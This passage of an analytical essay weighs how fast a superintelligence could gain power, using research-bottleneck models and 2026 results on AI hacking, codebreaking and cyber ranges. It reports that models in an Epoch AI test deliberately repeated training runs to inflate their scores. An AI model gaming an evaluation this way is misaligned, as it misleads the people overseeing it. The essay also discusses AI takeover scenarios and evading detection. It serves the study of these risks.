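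Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. He accepts a theoretical limit on how much can be learned from evidence, but thinks human scientists are nowhere near it. One bit of information can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so twenty yes-or-no answers could pick out at best one possibility in about a million.

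A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the observations have to be of the right kind, and that sharper images don't help if they don't capture the relevant information. Once an AI has established that the apple accelerates steadily, more frames of the same video add almost nothing. A video of two apples might seem to count against Newton's theory of gravity, because they fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, with heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. The physicist also shows pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics,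 made by software that used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

A commenter on the reply pointed out that general relativity predicts almost exactly the same motion for the apple as Newton's theory does, and may be about as simple when written as an equation. A superintelligence would then have good reason to consider both. This is a fair defence of what Yudkowsky wrote, since he claimed only that relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration. But the AI couldn't rely on relativity while it was only one of many candidates. To know that relativity was right, it would need something like the precise records of Mercury's orbit that astronomers collected over centuries.

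Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, uses history to argue against Yudkowsky's view. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that Archimedes was about as brilliant as Einstein but could never have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, good records of the planets, and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. On a scale where prehistoric knowledge is step 0 and relativity is step 1,000, Luuk places Archimedes at about step 150 and Einstein at about 950. He thinks no amount of intelligence would have let Archimedes cover the steps between them in one lifetime.

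The argument is weaker than it looks, because some of what Archimedes lacked was mathematics, which people developed mostly by thinking. Two of the three discoveries Luuk says were beyond him, the normal distribution and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, are also mathematics. A mind ten thousand times faster, or ten thousand copies of Archimedes, might have reached them without experiments. But the planetary records and the experiment on light required people to build instruments and use them, for years in the case of the planets.

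An AI today also starts much further along than Archimedes did, because it can read what scientists have already published. Even in Yudkowsky's story, people make their fastest progress once they can read the aliens' physics papers, and they learn more from those papers than the aliens did. An AI might likewise find a great deal in existing biological data that scientists have missed. Its findings would still be predictions until somebody tested them. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012.

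### How much faster a better guesser finishes

Luuk also built a mathematical model of how much intelligence speeds up research that depends on tests. He imagines a searcher with a pool of untested ideas, of which a fraction r are productive, meaning that they would work if tried. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the searcher picks the best productive idea. The rest of the time, with probability 1 − β, it picks an idea at random, and the idea works with probability r. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore

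π = β + (1 − β)r

where π is just a label and has nothing to do with circles. A searcher needs 1/π tests on average for each success. If two searchers take equally long over each test, we can compare them by dividing one chance by the other:

M = π_high / π_low = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

The intelligence multiplier, M, is how many times faster the more intelligent searcher finishes. If every idea works, r is 1 and so is M, because even a random choice succeeds. As productive ideas become rarer, r approaches 0 and M rises towards β_high/β_low. M can't exceed this ratio, however hard the problem is.

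Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary scientist, and one idea in ten works. The superintelligence succeeds in 91 percent of its tests (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and the scientist in 19 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), so M is about 4.8. The superintelligence needs about 11 tests to get ten successes, and the scientist needs about 53.

If each test takes a day, the superintelligence finishes in 11 days and the scientist in 53. If each test takes 100 days, the superintelligence needs three years and the scientist more than fourteen. The superintelligence is about five times faster in both cases, but three years is a long time for a plan that depends on surprise. Being even smarter would hardly help, because a perfect searcher would still need ten tests, or 1,000 days, which is only about three months less.

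Slow tests delay the superintelligence and give other people time to notice what it is doing, but they also lengthen its lead over a less intelligent rival, from six weeks in the example with one-day tests to more than eleven years in the one with 100-day tests. That lead would last only if the rival couldn't copy the results or get a similar AI of its own, and eleven years would give it plenty of time to do either.

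The ceiling on M, which Luuk stresses, depends entirely on β_low, and nobody has measured β for a human scientist. If the scientist's β were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would be 90 instead of 9. Experts in some fields may well guess that badly. The minimum number of tests is a firmer limit because it doesn't depend on how well anyone guesses.

### Six simulated worlds

Luuk then ran simulations that were more like real research. Each simulated world has 100 real ideas, mixed with others that never work. Some real ideas affect how well others work, and some can't be tested until the searcher has confirmed others. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times and recorded how long the searchers took to make every gain they could. In two scenarios, ten of the most important steps also needed an approval, which made each take 20 times as long as a normal test in the digital world and five times as long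 in the physical one.

The table compares an ordinary searcher (β = 0.1) with a superintelligent one (β = 0.9). The unit of time is the duration of one digital test.

| Scenario | Length of a test | Duds per real idea | Known at the start | Ordinary searcher's time | Superintelligent searcher's time | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 1 | 0 | 70% | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
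| Disaster waiting to happen | 1 | 3 | 70% | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 1 | 9 | 10% | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approvals | 1 | 9 | 10% | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 100 | 9 | 10% | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approvals | 100 | 9 | 10% | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the two scenarios where most of the knowledge already exists, adding duds raises the multiplier from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary searcher takes more than four times as long, while the superintelligence's speed hardly changes. So a large multiplier can mean that the ordinary searcher is wasting time, not that the superintelligence is making rapid progress. Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a sudden takeover, because intelligence adds little if the remaining work is easy, and the tests take too long if it is hard and physical.

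Even a perfect searcher needed about 95 times as long in the simulated physical world (902 units of time) as in the digital one (9.4). Luuk built most of this gap into the simulation by making physical tests take 100 times longer, though ideas also interact in more complicated ways in his physical world. The simulation doesn't measure how long tests take in real biology, but it shows that cleverness does very little to close the gap once test times differ that much.

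Approvals cut the multiplier from 8.6 to 2.8 in the digital world and from 8.9 to 5.5 in the physical one. In the digital world, they made the superintelligence almost five times slower and the ordinary searcher only 1.6 times slower. Luuk concludes that approvals hold back the more intelligent party disproportionately, which is true in proportion to their speed. But approvals also increased the superintelligence's lead from 80 units to about 95, so the ordinary searcher fell further behind. Approvals give outsiders time to react, but they would help the ordinary searcher keep up only if the superintelligence alone had to obtain them, in which case the multiplier would fall to about 1.8.

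The searchers also can't skip an approval, whereas breaking into a computer mostly involves skipping them. Luuk accepts that approvals can't stop an AI that gets around them and acts before anyone responds. He thinks this is most likely where everything is digital and no step needs a physical key or a second person.

### What the model leaves out

Each of Luuk's tests answers one question about one idea, but a better-designed test can rule out many ideas at once. If one faulty bulb has darkened a string of 1,000 Christmas lights, finding it by replacing bulbs one by one would take about 500 attempts on average. Testing half of the remaining bulbs at a time would take only ten, since each result rules out half of them, which is the most that Yudkowsky's limit allows. If each test took 100 days, this would cut the search from about 137 years to less than three.

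Luuk replies that more informative tests would make little difference, because his perfect searcher already uses close to the minimum number. But that is the minimum only if each test can confirm just one idea. If one experiment could settle five ideas, the perfect searcher in the earlier example would need two tests rather than ten, or 200 days rather than 1,000. One would expect a superintelligence to be good at designing such experiments. How many ideas it could test at once depends on the subject, because ideas that must build on one another can't all go into the same experiment.

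Running tests in parallel would favour the less intelligent side. In the example with 100-day tests, if the ten successes don't depend on one another, scientists with 60 or 70 laboratories could run all their tests at once and would probably finish in 100 days. The superintelligence would avoid most of the cost but could not finish any sooner. If each success depended on the one before, there would have to be at least ten rounds of tests. Scientists with 20 laboratories would have about a 98 percent chance of at least one success in each round and would finish in a little over 1,000 days, while a superintelligence with a single laboratory would take about 1,100. Luuk points out that parallel testing on this scale takes money and permission, so an AI would first need a good deal of control over the world to do it.

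Simulation might let an AI skip some tests. If it could settle eight of the ten questions by computer, only two physical tests would remain, and the minimum would drop from 1,000 days to 200 plus computing time. The space-probe designers in MIRI's comparison can rely on simulations this way because physicists know the laws of motion very precisely. Simulations of a living body are less trustworthy because of chaos and missing data.

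A new testing method also has to be validated before anyone can rely on it. Suppose an AI spends 500 days validating a method that shortens later tests from 100 days to ten. Ten successes then take 610 days in total instead of about 1,100, and a hundred take 1,600 instead of 11,000, so the method saves much more time in a long research programme than in a short one. Luuk says the strongest assumption in his model is that tests never get faster, and agrees that better instruments could speed up later tests a great deal.

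Finally, real researchers reuse their results. In Luuk's simulations, a confirmed idea may allow the searcher to test new ones, but it never makes those tests quicker. If each success made the next test 20 percent shorter, a perfect searcher would get its ten successes in about 450 days instead of 1,000. Reuse could also turn a small lead into a large one, because whoever got the first result would also get the second one sooner. But published results help rivals just as much, which is one reason an AI or a company that wanted to stay ahead might keep its findings secret.

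Four of these five omissions mean that Luuk overstates how long a superintelligence would take. The fifth, parallel testing, can also shorten its research, but mainly helps a large number of less clever people compete with it. If at least one necessary test is slow and has no good substitute, none of the five removes the waiting.

### When thinking is only part of the work

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computer's work helps only as much as the rest of the work allows. The same arithmetic applies to any project. If a share p of the project goes s times faster, the whole project goes

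1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. Suppose thinking takes up 60 percent of a research project. Making the thinking ten times faster makes the project about 2.2 times faster. If the thinking took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40 percent would take as long as before. A ten-year project would still take four years. If thinking were 99 percent of the work, the limit would be 100 times.

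Amdahl's law treats the other 40 percent as fixed, but people change how they work when one input becomes abundant. A scientist with unlimited thinking time might plan carefully enough to skip half the experiments. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is 2 and researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of experiments, a laboratory will run 2 percent more experiments per researcher.

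When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. When it is below 1, they are complements, and more thinking eventually stops helping. Amdahl's law is the economists' standard formula with σ set to 0.5. With the 60:40 split above, a hundred times as much thinking would raise output about 2.5 times. If σ were 2, it would raise output about 41 times, and output could keep rising without limit as thinking increased.

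In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research, where experiments are mostly trial training runs that use a lot of computing power. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how computing per employee changed with prices. When they counted computing power as the input, they estimated that σ was 2.58, so researchers and computing were strong substitutes. But the companies' largest models kept growing, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest model. When they counted the number of such experiments instead, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

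The estimates conflict because they use different prices for computing. The first calculation uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages over the decade. Since the companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, they were probably substituting it for labour. The second uses the cost of a single experiment with one of the latest models, which rose over the same period. On that measure, the companies spent a growing share on computing because they probably had no alternative to it.

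The data are too limited to decide between the two estimates, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, which in effect holds the number of large experiments constant. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

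Whitfill and Wu find it plausible that AI systems with a fixed supply of computers could improve themselves explosively if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, they think this is unlikely, because each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find. Economists have not settled the matter since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites their work in listing computing for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over research tasks from people, but leaves this bottleneck for future research.

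No one has estimated σ for hacking or vaccine research in the same way. It would probably vary between stages of the same project. Careful thought can replace many early experiments on which molecule to try, but it can't easily replace a clinical trial that a regulator requires.

### Two digital cases from October 2026

If slow tests are the main obstacle, AI should do best where it can check its own work quickly. Two results from October 2026 offer some evidence on whether it does.

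On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its models on 372 open problems in mathematics. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000.

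Few fields are less limited by experiments than mathematics, and the model settled questions in hours that mathematicians had failed to answer for years. This suggests that Archimedes might have got much further if he could have thought faster. But the model made progress on only about 9 percent of the problems and fully solved about 6 percent. For the other 3,600 or so, being able to check answers quickly wasn't enough. Some may have needed more computing time, since OpenAI produced one of its most important results, about the distribution of prime numbers, outside its standard procedure. Others may have needed an idea that the model couldn't find with any amount of computing time.

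The research group Epoch AI tested two models on a different kind of digital problem, inventing a method for training AI that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours on the processors used for AI training, worth thousands of dollars, but no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the improvement that the human researchers had made, or 35 percent on a more generous measure that ignored how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

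Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by luck, and their records show they knew this would inflate their scores. Their tests were digital, but each used expensive computing time and gave a noisy result, which is much easier to misread than the pass or fail result of checking a proof.

More computing time might not have fixed this. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that seemed to have memorised the original paper, did not match it either. Fable 5.1 tried the human method but gave up after several experiments went badly. These models already had the idea, so something else must have held them back, such as a lack of the skill needed to make it work. This was a single task, though, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

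Hacking is more like the mathematics than like the training experiment, because testing an exploit is usually quick and gives a clear result.

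## Controlled tests of hacking and codebreaking

Software suits a fast thinker unusually well. Anyone can download the source code of Linux, the free operating system behind most of the world's web servers, run a copy on their own machine, and attack it thousands of times a day without anybody noticing. An exploit that works on that copy will often work on others, because millions of computers run the same program. Luuk argued that approvals would hold back a superintelligence, but he made an exception for fully digital work like this.

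Clear tests, such as whether a program crashes, also make it harder for a model to inflate its score the way the models in Epoch AI's experiment did. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox web browser 112 flaws found by its model Opus 4.6, and that every one was real.

### Flaws that had survived for decades

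Carlini and his colleagues at Anthropic spent several weeks before April 2026 testing a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. It found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and it would have let an attacker remotely crash other people's machines. Another flaw, in FFmpeg, was 16 years old. FFmpeg is a free program that nearly every major video service relies on. Few programs are tested more thoroughly, and researchers have written papers on how to test it.

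These discoveries are good evidence of better thinking, because capable people had read the same code for years and missed the flaws. They are weaker evidence of power, since crashing a computer falls far short of controlling it, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full set of a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and found several dozen other problems. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

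Mythos Preview improved even more at writing exploits. Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, had found a set of flaws in Firefox, which the browser's makers then fixed. Anthropic asked both models to write exploits for the unfixed version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another test, on about a thousand free software projects, Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 gained complete control of none.

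Mythos Preview still couldn't exploit some of the flaws it found. For example, it found a serious flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart, but couldn't write a working exploit. That attempt failed between the second link and the third, where a plan has to pass a test.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues say the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This supports the view that a generally smarter system would also be a better hacker. But coding is much closer to hacking than most skills are, so we can't tell from this result whether the same improvements would make a model better at running a military campaign or predicting how a patient will respond to a drug.

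Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. Skilled hackers have always been scarce, and criminal groups and governments have had to recruit and pay them. A model that does the skilled work removes much of that limit for anyone with access to it. Anthropic therefore first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and software developers, so that they could repair their products.

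The model found flaws faster than people could check and fix them. Anthropic had thousands more flaws that the model rated as serious, and hired security contractors to check the reports by hand before sending them on. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of the first 198 reports. When Anthropic published its findings, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws.

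### 948 ways to take over a Linux computer

In October 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on a single large target, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls everything else on the computer. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a system of agents that finds flaws, confirms them, writes exploits and drafts repairs without human help. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage.

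| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws examined | 2,308 |
| Flaws that the agents could reproduce | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws that gave root access | 948 |

The last number is smaller than the one above it because some exploits used variants of the same flaw. About 41 percent of the suspected flaws led to full control of the computer. OpenAI had the agents attack a standard version of Linux with its protections switched on. The run cost $1.21 million, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. Running the agents and analysing the results took ten days.

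All 948 flaws are local, so an intruder can use them only after getting onto the machine some other way. They can then make a small break-in much worse. For example, a student with an ordinary account on a university server could use one to read everybody's files, and so could a thief who had stolen the student's password. The number of flaws matters mainly to the defenders, because they have to fix them all.

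OpenAI had run a similar search in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found 166 flaws of the same kind for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October model found more than five times as many, even though Linux's developers had spent three more months repairing the kernel. OpenAI spent about 2.4 times as much in October, which accounts for part of the increase, but the newer model also found about 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar.

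The July search had evidently missed most of the flaws, and the October search may have missed many too. A defender who fixes every flaw that one model can find may still be exposed to the next model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. At the same price per unit of computing, GPT-6 Astra's successes would also have cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

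So a more capable model does appear to let its owner find flaws that rivals with weaker models don't know about. How long this advantage lasts depends on how fast others find the same flaws. In a sample of the October exploits, OpenAI identified at least ten techniques that were new even to the outside experts it consulted, so rivals might not have found some of the flaws for a while.

OpenAI's researchers reviewed hundreds of reports and proposed repairs, then sent them to the kernel's developers, starting with the most serious. By the end of the ten days, according to Radar Digital, developers had fixed 61 of the flaws, were preparing repairs for 43 more and were publicly discussing another 299. More than half showed no public sign of progress. Some of the progress was independent of OpenAI's reports, so other people were already finding some of the same flaws. The kernel's developers fixed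 more than a thousand vulnerabilities that October, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

### Codebreaking

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Codebreakers need even less from the outside world than people looking for flaws in programs, because they can test an idea with pencil and paper or a short calculation.

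HAWK was a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Digital signatures let a computer check, for example, that a software update really comes from its maker. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, future machines that could break many of today's signatures, and experts had reviewed it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

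Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking it. Halving the strength therefore reduces the work to its square root. A key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps to break, and one with 64 bits takes about 2^64. An attacker whose computers carry out a billion billion steps per second would need about ten trillion years to break the stronger key and about 18 seconds to break the weaker one.

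No one was yet using HAWK, so the attack put nobody's data at risk. Governments invite experts to attack candidate standards to weed out weak ones before anyone depends on them. Still, a model and one researcher took only days to find an attack that specialists had missed for two years, and they didn't need a laboratory or anybody's permission.

A more serious result followed on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discovery while testing unreleased models, and both told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

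The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. But both companies have brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. According to the news site The Record (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but it also saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and shops use online.

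An algorithm can have a real weakness that is still impractical to exploit. A practical break in a common encryption algorithm, though, would be much more valuable to an attacker than a flaw in Linux. A software maker can usually fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a broken algorithm has to be replaced in every product that relies on it, including cash machines and cars that seldom get updates. Anyone who had saved copies of messages encrypted with the algorithm could also use the break to read them, even after the algorithm was replaced. A party that found such a break and kept it secret could have a strategic advantage for years.

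But two rival companies reached similar results at about the same time, though outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses because neither named the algorithms. Replacements for the older algorithms also exist already. The danger would be greater if one developer were far ahead of everyone else, or if the weaknesses also affected the replacements.

### Attacks on whole networks

Besides exploiting a flaw, an intruder in a company's network typically has to find out which computers are there, move from one to another, and recover when something fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can do all of this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that it builds.

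One range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery in a factory or power station. It has only seven steps but was harder for models. In late 2026 AISI added Zero Energy, a much better protected company network.

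The table puts together results from several of AISI's publications.

| Model | Released | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | The Last Ones | 1.7 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The Last Ones | 9.8 of 32 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The Last Ones | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | April 2026 | The Last Ones | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
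| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | Zero Energy | Finished in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Zero Energy | Finished in all 12 runs |

The averages for GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models under the same computing limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. This improvement required more money but no extra skill from the person running the model.

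More computing brought diminishing returns, however. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. If the pattern and the price both held, the next equal improvement would raise the cost to $850 and the one after that to $8,500. On this range, using a better model helped much more than using ten times as many tokens. The average number of steps rose almost sixfold in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, with no increase in tokens.

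AISI's shorter hacking tests soon became too easy for newer models. AISI had been estimating the longest tasks that models could complete at least 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview solved the longest tasks every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

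The exact figures are uncertain because only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and AISI relied on experts' guesses about how long people would need for most tasks. But the upward trend isn't in much doubt. METR, a nonprofit that makes similar measurements for programming, found a doubling time of 4.2 months.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a test range that imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the models found routes nobody had intended.

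Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news stories compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range, but nobody has published how long a team of human hackers would take to pass the test.

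Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI was most struck that both Astra models did “original and experimental security research”, by forming theories about the network, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its ranges before. This is better evidence about intelligence than the earlier results, because a model might find a planted weakness by recognising it from its training, while finding a route that the network's designers don't know about takes more than recall.

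GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range. AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the difference between the models may be smaller than 0 against 12 suggests. Even so, within about four months OpenAI's models went from never finishing the range to always finishing it. A modest improvement in ability can have this effect when an attack has many steps. A model with a 90 percent chance of completing each of 30 steps finishes about 4 percent of the time, while one with a 99 percent chance at each step finishes about 74 percent of the time.

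OpenAI had already rated both Astra models “Critical” for hacking, the top level on its scale, and AISI's results support the rating. One test for this level is whether a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a general goal.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well on three new ranges as a model Anthropic had released in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download in November. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, got less far on The Last Ones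 than the leading models, but a full run cost only $1.19.

A typical successful run on Zero Energy took less than two days, so even a lead of about half a year leaves time for many attacks. But a developer that wanted lasting control would have to use that lead to gain an advantage that rivals couldn't undo once they had similar models.

### Networks with nobody watching

Nobody was defending any of these networks while the models attacked them. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts inside the network and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. An attacker that can try everything without worrying about detection will succeed more often than one that has to avoid being noticed.

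Zero Energy was more realistic, with automatic security controls that AISI set up following standard good practice, but it had no security team to respond. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The next version will have separate tests for breaking in from outside and for moving around inside the network.

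Other differences from a real company could help the attacker or the defender. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, so a model had less to search but also less to exploit. It also had no real employees, who notice when their computers behave strangely but also reuse passwords and open attachments they shouldn't. The models had no internet access, which a real intruder would have.

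AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. This was the right choice for testing what greater intelligence makes possible, because an AI acting on its own goals would not refuse its own requests, and a thief who stole the model's files could try to remove the safeguards.

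AISI calls its results “a floor, not a ceiling”, since the models can probably do more than this range required. That is reasonable as a claim about ability, but the models might succeed less often against a real company, because a defended network could stop a model that can do everything Zero Energy required.

Alias Robotics tested attackers against its automated defender, which changed the network's settings during an attack. Its paper, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, reports that the attackers succeeded between 0 and 55 percent of the time, depending on the setup. The company promotes its own defensive software, so it has a reason to present the results favourably.

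How much a lower success rate helps defenders depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose defenders reduce an intruder's chance of success to 5 percent per company. A criminal willing to rob any company can attack 100 of them and have a better than 99 percent chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. An AI that needed one particular company's computers would still fail 95 percent of the time on its first attempt, and that attempt might alert the staff. An AI that wanted most of the world's computers would get about 5 percent of them.

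Defenders would also have had time to act. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, about two working days. A security team that noticed the intruder in the first eight hours could have disconnected the computers it was using and changed the passwords it had stolen. No one was watching the network, so AISI couldn't find out whether the model would have stayed hidden that long.

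## Break-ins and defence in the field

Long before AI could help them, people were breaking into hundreds of thousands of computers at a time, often with worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Unlike AISI's practice networks, these computers had owners who wanted to regain control of them, so the history of worms shows both how far an intruder's access spreads and how long it lasts.

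### Worms

| Worm | First seen | What it reached | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 2003 | More than 75,000 machines in ten minutes | Network operators blocked its traffic, and owners restarted and repaired their machines |
| Conficker | 2008 | Between 9 and 15 million machines by January 2009, on various estimates | Defenders cut off its makers in 2009, but many machines stayed infected |
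| WannaCry | 2017 | More than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries | A researcher activated a kill switch the same evening |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Tens of thousands of machines at one company alone | Victims rebuilt their machines |

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Human defenders had no time to respond. The San Diego Supercomputer Center put the number of infected machines at 75,000. At the initial rate, the worm would have spread from one machine to that many in under two and a half minutes, but it clogged the networks it was spreading through. A more intelligent attacker could hardly have gone faster, because Slammer's makers had done all their thinking in advance.

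Conficker and WannaCry exploited flaws that were already publicly known. Microsoft had released a patch (a repair for the flaw) before Conficker appeared, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked it by January 2009. WannaCry used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that every infected organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) had an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows, although a central NHS body had sent out critical alerts in the two months before the attack. That body had already inspected 88 of England's 236 hospital and health trusts, and none had passed.

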